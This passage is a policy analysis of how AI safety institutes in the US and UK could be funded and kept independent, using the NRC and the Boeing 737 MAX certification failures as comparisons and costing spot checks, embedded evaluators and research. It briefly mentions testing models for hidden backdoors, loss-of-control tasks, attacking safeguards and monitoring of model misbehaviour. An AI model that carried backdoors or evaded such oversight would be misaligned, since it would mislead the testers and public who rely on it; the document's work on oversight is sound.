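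The NRC gets a larger share of its money from fees, but recent arguments about its independence have been about political pressure. *NRC members called back to Capitol Hill* (Portuondo, May 2026) reported that lawmakers feared the agency was losing its independence under the Trump administration, and that its chair had tried to reassure them. The White House has also ordered changes to the agency's fees. The NRC charges for some work by the hour, at a proposed rate of $336 for 2026, and *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) describes new caps on the total bill. A cap makes costs predictable for applicants, but if a difficult review costs more than the cap, somebody else has to pay for the extra hours or the agency has to stop work on it.

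### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated checking

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises people outside the agency, including manufacturers' own employees, to do some of the work. At the end of 2025 it had 1,889 individual designees in aircraft certification and 63 organisations with delegated powers, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. Boeing, for example, employs and pays a unit that approves designs and carries out inspections on the FAA's behalf.

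Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing's unit did much of the certification work. An early safety assessment assumed that MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees each time it activated. Boeing later changed the software to allow 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff did not know, and the agency approved the aircraft without understanding the system that would cause both crashes.

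The Boeing employees who did the FAA's work also had a conflict of interest. Delaying a certificate would cost their employer money, and Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by a House committee, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

The 737 MAX crashes don't prove that all delegation is dangerous. Airliners became very safe over decades in which the FAA delegated a great deal, and a manufacturer's engineers usually know an aircraft better than anyone in government. Delegation failed on the MAX because the FAA lacked the information and expertise to notice problems that Boeing's staff had missed or not disclosed.

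Congress tightened the system in 2020, and the FAA has since published rules for identifying and dealing with interference in the work of these company units. Even so, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, this time because of a manufacturing fault. The agency hired 60 engineers in the 2025 fiscal year but lost 91, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. Its 2027 request includes $5.3 million for 45 new posts to oversee manufacturers and operators, partly to put more inspectors on Boeing's factory floor.

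### Developers already do most of the checking

AI companies' own staff do most of the checking, usually without a regulator overseeing them. Members of Boeing's unit had legal duties to the FAA, which could take away their authority. By contrast, an AI developer's safety researchers answer only to their employer, and the auditors required by the White House accord will work for companies that chose them.

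An institute can't take over all this testing, and probably shouldn't try. A developer could run most of the tests to a public standard, while the institute repeated a random sample and concentrated on the most dangerous abilities. The institute would need enough experts to recognise a bad test, and the developer's testers would need legal protection from pressure, of the kind the FAA's rules now try to provide.

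The change to MCAS suggests that developers should also have to report changes they make to a model after outsiders have tested an early version, and let it be tested again. These changes may include further training, new tools or looser safeguards. Such a rule would cost the government little. Without one, an institute could approve of a model that differs from the one the public gets.

### What fees on AI developers would look like

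Lawmakers have made a few attempts to charge AI developers. An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large models, would have created a state office for frontier models and let it charge developers fees to cover its costs. Legislators removed the office before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed. European regulators already charge big technology companies for other purposes. The European Commission charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervision fee of up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, charges large internet companies fees to fund its enforcement of online safety law.

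An institute could bill developers by the hour, as the NRC does. In the example of testing one model on 50 long tasks, staff time for elicitation, checking results and attacking safeguards came to about 1,100 hours. At $336 an hour, the developer would pay about $370,000, a third of the fee for a biosimilar application. Testing fifteen models a year would bring in $5.5 million, more than half of the US center's budget.

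Hourly fees would not pay for much else, though, because an institute could not bill anyone for research, advice to ministers or tests of a Chinese model that anyone can download. The NRC gets only $188.2 million of its fee income from services to particular companies and about $630.6 million from annual fees, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. An AI institute would need something similar to the annual fees, such as a levy on computing. A levy of 0.05 percent on the $175 billion that the five largest developers may spend in 2026 would raise about $88 million, including $25 million from OpenAI. That total is almost exactly the UK institute's present budget.

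A stronger objection to charging AI companies fees than the cost, which would be small, is that so few companies would pay them. Hundreds of drug companies share the FDA's fees, so the agency doesn't depend much on any one of them. OpenAI alone would provide more than a quarter of an AI institute's fees, and the institute might hesitate to cause trouble for it. Britain would also have to charge companies based mostly in California, perhaps according to their British sales.

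These risks are manageable if the law fixes the levy, companies pay it into the treasury whatever the test results, and the legislature sets the institute's budget separately. A developer that disliked a finding could then lobby for a lower levy but could not directly reduce the institute's income. The institute would still be exposed to political pressure, and a levy would not make the US center more independent of the White House.

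### Donations, lobbying and free credits

OpenAI has asked for more public funding for the US center, and companies in other industries ask the same for their regulators. The Aerospace Industries Association wants Congress to keep funding for the FAA's certification service at or above $379.2 million, so that the service can recruit and train engineers and inspectors. The association's members need FAA certificates before they can sell an aircraft, so they lose sales when the regulator is slow.

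An AI developer doesn't need the center's approval, so its motives must differ from those of a company that does. It may want a respected government tester to make customers more confident, or to persuade states that they don't need their own rules. The money it lobbies for is still public, and the developer can't take it back. Its request is a poor reason to refuse the money, though it does justify looking closely at any conditions the developer suggests.

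The EPIC Act's proposed foundation for NIST would be riskier because developers could give to it directly. IFP wants the foundation to pay for partnerships and fellowships while Congress keeps funding the center's core work. That division is sensible, but it would be hard to maintain because Congress may give the center less if it knows donors will pay for fellows. Drug fees come with a minimum level of taxpayer funding to guard against this. The foundation would need a similar rule, as well as a ban on using developers' donations for evaluations.

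Britain has accepted far more from developers for its new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government is putting in £100 million, or about $134 million according to Moon's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Neither company is contributing cash, as Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also notes. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the total at up to £300 million, so the two companies account for as much as two-thirds of it.

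That headline overstates the money gained, because the companies set the price of their own credits and the lab can use them only on those companies' models. It can't use them to pay a biologist or buy a freezer.

How much independence the lab loses depends on what it does. It will use AI to detect biological threats and develop vaccines, so it is mainly a customer, like a hospital that accepts discounted software. The conflict becomes serious if ministers ask the lab's scientists whether the same models are too dangerous to release. The scientists would be judging companies that supply most of their computing, and they might lose access if they answered honestly. Ministers should put that question to the UK institute instead.

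The institute also receives some industry money. OpenAI is providing about a fifth of the funding for the Alignment Project, and the UK government lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the other backers. It is less troubling for developers to fund this research than to pay for tests, because the grants go to outside researchers and an expert board advises the programme. Still, a developer that helps pay for alignment research has an interest in which problems the researchers study.

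An institute should accept free credits for evaluations, provided it could manage without them. A developer could commit a fixed amount for several years, with no right to cancel it after a bad result and no say in how testers use it. The institute would keep enough cash to buy the same computing at the public price. A set of long tasks costs $30,000 to $300,000 per model, so testing 15 models a year would cost at most $4.5 million. That maximum is about 5 percent of the UK institute's budget but nearly half of the US center's, so the US center would find it much harder to manage without free credits.

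## What scale of public capacity would be enough?

The right size for a safety institute depends on the job a government gives it. Spot checks of a few major releases would cost roughly $13 million a year. Testing every major model from five developers, with evaluators working inside each company, would cost about $51 million. A public research programme that trains its own models might cost $72 million, or several times that. Published proposals for the US center range from $20 million to $100 million a year, and only IFP's includes a detailed calculation.

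### Proposals for the US center

| Proposal | Amount per year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, June 2026 | $20 million | No calculation reported |
| IFP, "limited" center | $26 million | Staff for the most basic tasks, plus other costs |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $28 million | Existing $11 million, plus $17 million for more testing |
| IFP, "equipped" center | $84 million | Staff for every task in the administration's AI plan, plus other costs |
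| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | Obernolte's judgement of the workload |
| Matching Britain's share of government spending | $850 million | IFP's calculation (about $350 million using total public spending) |

The House bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted more, but without endangering the bill. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

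In July Obernolte put the question to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Kratsios agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" and wanted to bring in experts for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte said the eventual need would be "closer to $100 million a year". That may be right, but neither news report includes a calculation to support it. By then the center's funding had been $10 million a year for three fiscal years in a row.

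The $850 million figure measures national effort, not the cost of the work. Testing a model costs about the same in either country, so a bigger economy doesn't need a proportionally bigger testing team.

Nobody appears to have published a similar costing for the UK institute. The government's extra £120 million came without a public list of the staff and computing it should buy. The need for public capacity may also grow if Parliament passes the proposed power to inspect AI companies, because inspections would require staff.

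### How IFP reached $84 million

IFP started with the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had given the center. It sorted them into four workstreams, estimated how many staff each would need, and compared the results with staffing at similar bodies such as the UK institute. It also interviewed people at leading evaluation organisations. IFP is an advocate as well as an analyst, and it signed the April letter in which ARI and others asked Congress for more money without naming a sum.

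The table breaks the $84 million down. IFP published the workstream costs and the percentages, and the other amounts follow from them.

| Part of the budget | Cost | People at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
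| Leadership and support staff | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overhead (10 percent of staff costs) | $6.5 million | – |
| Contracts and grants (10 percent of staff costs and overhead) | $7.1 million | – |
| Computing (8 percent of staff costs and overhead) | $5.7 million | – |

The four workstreams add up to $52.0 million. Dividing the $84 million total by 1.18 removes contracts and computing and leaves $71.2 million. Dividing that by 1.10 removes overhead and leaves a staff bill of $64.7 million, enough for about 185 people. The $12.7 million difference between the staff bill and the four workstreams must be leadership and support.

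That difference implies one support worker for every four technical and policy staff, more than the one for every six to ten that IFP says it assumed. IFP's stated ratios would give a total of $74 million to $79 million. However, IFP describes its figure as "up to" $84 million, and the discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people each task needs.

The largest workstream develops evaluations and standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities and guidance on matters such as secure government data centers. IFP assigns few people to general capability tests because it thinks companies already do these well. If the hardest tasks need replacing every year, the engineers who build the first tests will never be free for the other work IFP has planned for them.

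The same method gives about 57 people and $1.8 million for computing in the $26 million version. A center of that size would check new American and foreign models for hidden backdoors, Chinese propaganda and the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It would meet with industry twice a year, but could not run hackathons or work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

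The computing estimate is the weakest part of the costing. IFP bases it on the number of employees, but the cost of running tests depends on how many models come out and how long the tasks are. At $150,000 per model, near the middle of the estimated range for a set of 27-hour tasks, running one set on 15 models would use $2.3 million of the $5.7 million computing budget. Running three sets, for three kinds of danger, would exceed that budget at $6.8 million.

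Longer tests would make the shortfall much worse. If tasks grow tenfold in length over the next year and need 5 to 10 times as many tokens, a single set would cost $11 million to $23 million a year at today's token prices. Even if prices halved, that set would cost one to two times the whole computing budget. The center could move money from contracts or accept free credits from developers, but a fixed 8 percent share for computing is hard to defend for an institute whose main work is testing.

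IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The country can clearly afford that, but the comparison doesn't show whether $84 million is the right amount.

### Congress after the November elections

The elections have not yet changed the center's budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills for the 2027 fiscal year on 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the kinds of research the committee wants NIST and other science agencies to pursue. The House and Senate still have to agree on a final bill.

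Temporary funding for most agencies expires on 11 December. The House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. The draft includes full-year funding for veterans' programmes, military construction and Congress, but not for the Commerce Department.

A long delay would make a large increase harder to use. By 19 March, nearly half the fiscal year will have passed, and the center will have received a little under $5 million at its current rate. If Congress then gave it the full $28 million, it would have about $23 million for the remaining six months. It could not sensibly hire fast enough to spend that much in the time left, though it could carry some over if the law allowed.

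Obernolte's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, unless it becomes law first. IFP wants the administration to request the full $84 million in its budget proposal for 2028. In the meantime, IFP suggests using the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which usually has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. The fund would be better suited to building a first set of tests than to paying permanent salaries.

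### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a larger role for outside testers than the one IFP costed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that the auditor could be a federal agency or a private body with a government licence. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its model weights from theft.

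Embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access", so they could watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people making them. Amodei first committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and it has since begun on a small scale, with six METR employees at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto publication of their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

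OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

Anthropic is also trying a short pause that could help testers. It plans to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so 14 days is just about enough for this one evaluation if testers get access on the first day.

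### The case against a much bigger institute

Some of an institute's work would duplicate what companies already do. Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, about as many people as the UK institute's whole technical staff, and they will know Anthropic's models better than visiting officials can. An institute therefore has good reason not to repeat every routine test. It has less reason to leave testing to the company when a test requires classified knowledge or when the public has to decide whether to believe the company's result.

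A shortage of people, which Kratsios also raised with Congress, is a more serious problem. IFP's equipped center would have 185 staff, more than eight times as many as the present budget can pay for. If the center hired 30 more people a year than it lost, it would take over five years to reach that size. It could grow faster by recruiting from METR or Apollo Research, but that would not give the country more testers.

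Extra money can also produce weak results if testers see only finished models, because they miss incidents during development, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that these testers also miss the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do when a model behaves badly. Apollo Research wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in arguing for deeper access. Doubling the budget for tests of finished models would not show testers either the incidents or the procedures.

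Public testing capacity would matter a great deal if a law made testing compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the US center to evaluate frontier models before release. The center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the center missed a deadline. If 15 major models were due for release in a year and the center could test only five in time, the other ten could be released before the center had tested them.

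Private evaluators could do some of the work without using public money. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year between them, more than four times the UK institute's budget and 40 times the US center's. Some of the money will presumably go towards services that Accenture can sell to other clients, so not all of it will pay for scrutiny of Anthropic.

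The obvious difficulty is independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists its expectations of evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company they assess. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to developers. METR works in a research center that also hosts some of the developers' employees. Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

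Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they are funded. The plan would also rate evaluators and assign them to companies, to stop developers from picking the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A government that relied on private evaluators would still need enough experts to license them and notice poor work. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run system might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry.

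These objections are reasons to expand in stages, with access and budget growing together, but not to keep the US center at $10 million, which pays for very little of the work that public testers are best placed to do.

### Three jobs and what they would cost

The cost of an institute can be built up from the work it has to do. The estimates below use these assumptions:

- Five developers release 15 major models a year between them.
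- A technical employee costs about $433,000 a year. This is IFP's $350,000, plus one support worker for every eight technical staff and 10 percent for overhead.
- Each model attempts three sets of 50 long tasks, covering cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and loss of control. The institute builds new sets every year.
- Computing costs $150,000 per set for each model.
- Releases come in bunches, so the institute employs twice as many testers as it would need if they arrived evenly.

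**Spot checks of major releases.** The institute would test one model from each developer every year. Running the tasks, checking the results and attacking the safeguards takes about 58 weeks of one person's time per model. Five models would therefore need six or seven people if the work were spread evenly over the year. Doubling that to cover busy periods gives 13, and another six or seven people would design the tasks, for a total of 20. The institute would also pay outside professionals to time the tasks and would run one laboratory study with novices.

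**Full testing, with evaluators inside companies.** The institute tests all 15 models, which takes about 45 people including the task designers. It also places six people inside each of the five companies, the number METR has at Anthropic, bringing the total to 75 people. One investigation at each company every quarter, each using as much computing as METR's inquiry into the July attack (about $400,000), would cost $8 million a year. The institute also runs three laboratory studies.

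**Independent safety research.** The institute employs 50 researchers to study how dangerous behaviour develops and how to prevent it, compared with 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic on the narrow 2025 count. Each researcher has $1 million a year for computing. For comparison, if OpenAI gave safety work 1 percent of its development compute and shared it among 200 people, each would have $600,000 to $1.5 million. The number of developers has little effect on the capacity needed, because researchers can use a finding about one model to understand others.

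| | Spot checks | Full testing | Independent research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested per year | 5 | 15 | – |
| Technical staff | 20 | 75 | 50 |
| Staff and overhead | $9 million | $32 million | $22 million |
| Computing | $2 million | $15 million | $50 million |
| Outside professionals and laboratory studies | $2 million | $4 million | – |
| Total per year | $13 million | $51 million | $72 million |

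Full testing includes everything in the spot checks, so adding the two totals would count the spot checks twice. A government that wanted full testing and independent research would pay about $123 million.

The US center's $10 million wouldn't quite cover spot checks, even if the center did nothing else. The House bill's $20 million would cover them and leave about $7 million for standards, advice and work on Chinese models. IFP's $84 million would pay for full testing and for its workstreams on expertise and outreach, which come to about $17 million with support and overhead. That total looks sufficient, but full testing needs $15 million of computing and IFP allocates only $5.7 million, so more of the money should go to computing and less to staff.

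The UK institute's budget of $89 million a year is already enough to cover full testing, and paying British salaries would lower the cost. The institute would have to move staff from research and grants to testing, and it has no legal right to place them inside a company.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The two least certain assumptions are the number of staff and the amount of computing needed. Six evaluators per company may be too few for continuous monitoring. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, including holiday cover, so a team of six would have little time for anything else. Computing needs are uncertain because tasks keep getting longer and token prices keep changing. The table shows what happens if each job needs twice the staff, five times the computing, or both.

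| Job | Main estimate | Twice the staff | Five times the computing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | $13 million | $22 million | $22 million | $31 million |
| Full testing | $51 million | $84 million | $110 million | $143 million |
| Independent research | $72 million | $143 million | $272 million | $543 million |

The research estimates vary so widely because each researcher has a fixed computing allowance, so doubling the number of researchers also doubles the computing. Research has no natural stopping point, so a government has to choose a budget and then pick problems that fit it. The amount of testing needed is easier to estimate because the number of models and companies limits it.

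Spot checks stay fairly cheap on any of these assumptions. Full testing would cost about $51 million, or about $37 million if developers supplied all the computing. It could cost more than Obernolte's $100 million if computing needs grow fivefold, which could happen within a year if tasks keep getting longer and prices don't fall.

Each additional developer would add about $9 million a year to the cost of full testing, assuming it released three major models and accepted six evaluators in its offices. Testing ten developers instead of five would cost about $96 million a year. Testing Chinese developers would cost less because an American or British institute could test their public models but presumably couldn't send evaluators to their offices.

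The cost to the public also depends on who employs the evaluators. If licensed private bodies placed evaluators inside the companies at the developers' expense, and the institute kept two people per company to supervise them, full testing would cost the government about $35 million a year, a saving of $16 million. That saving is small for the US government, and it has to be weighed against the risk that the evaluators depend on the companies they are supposed to check.
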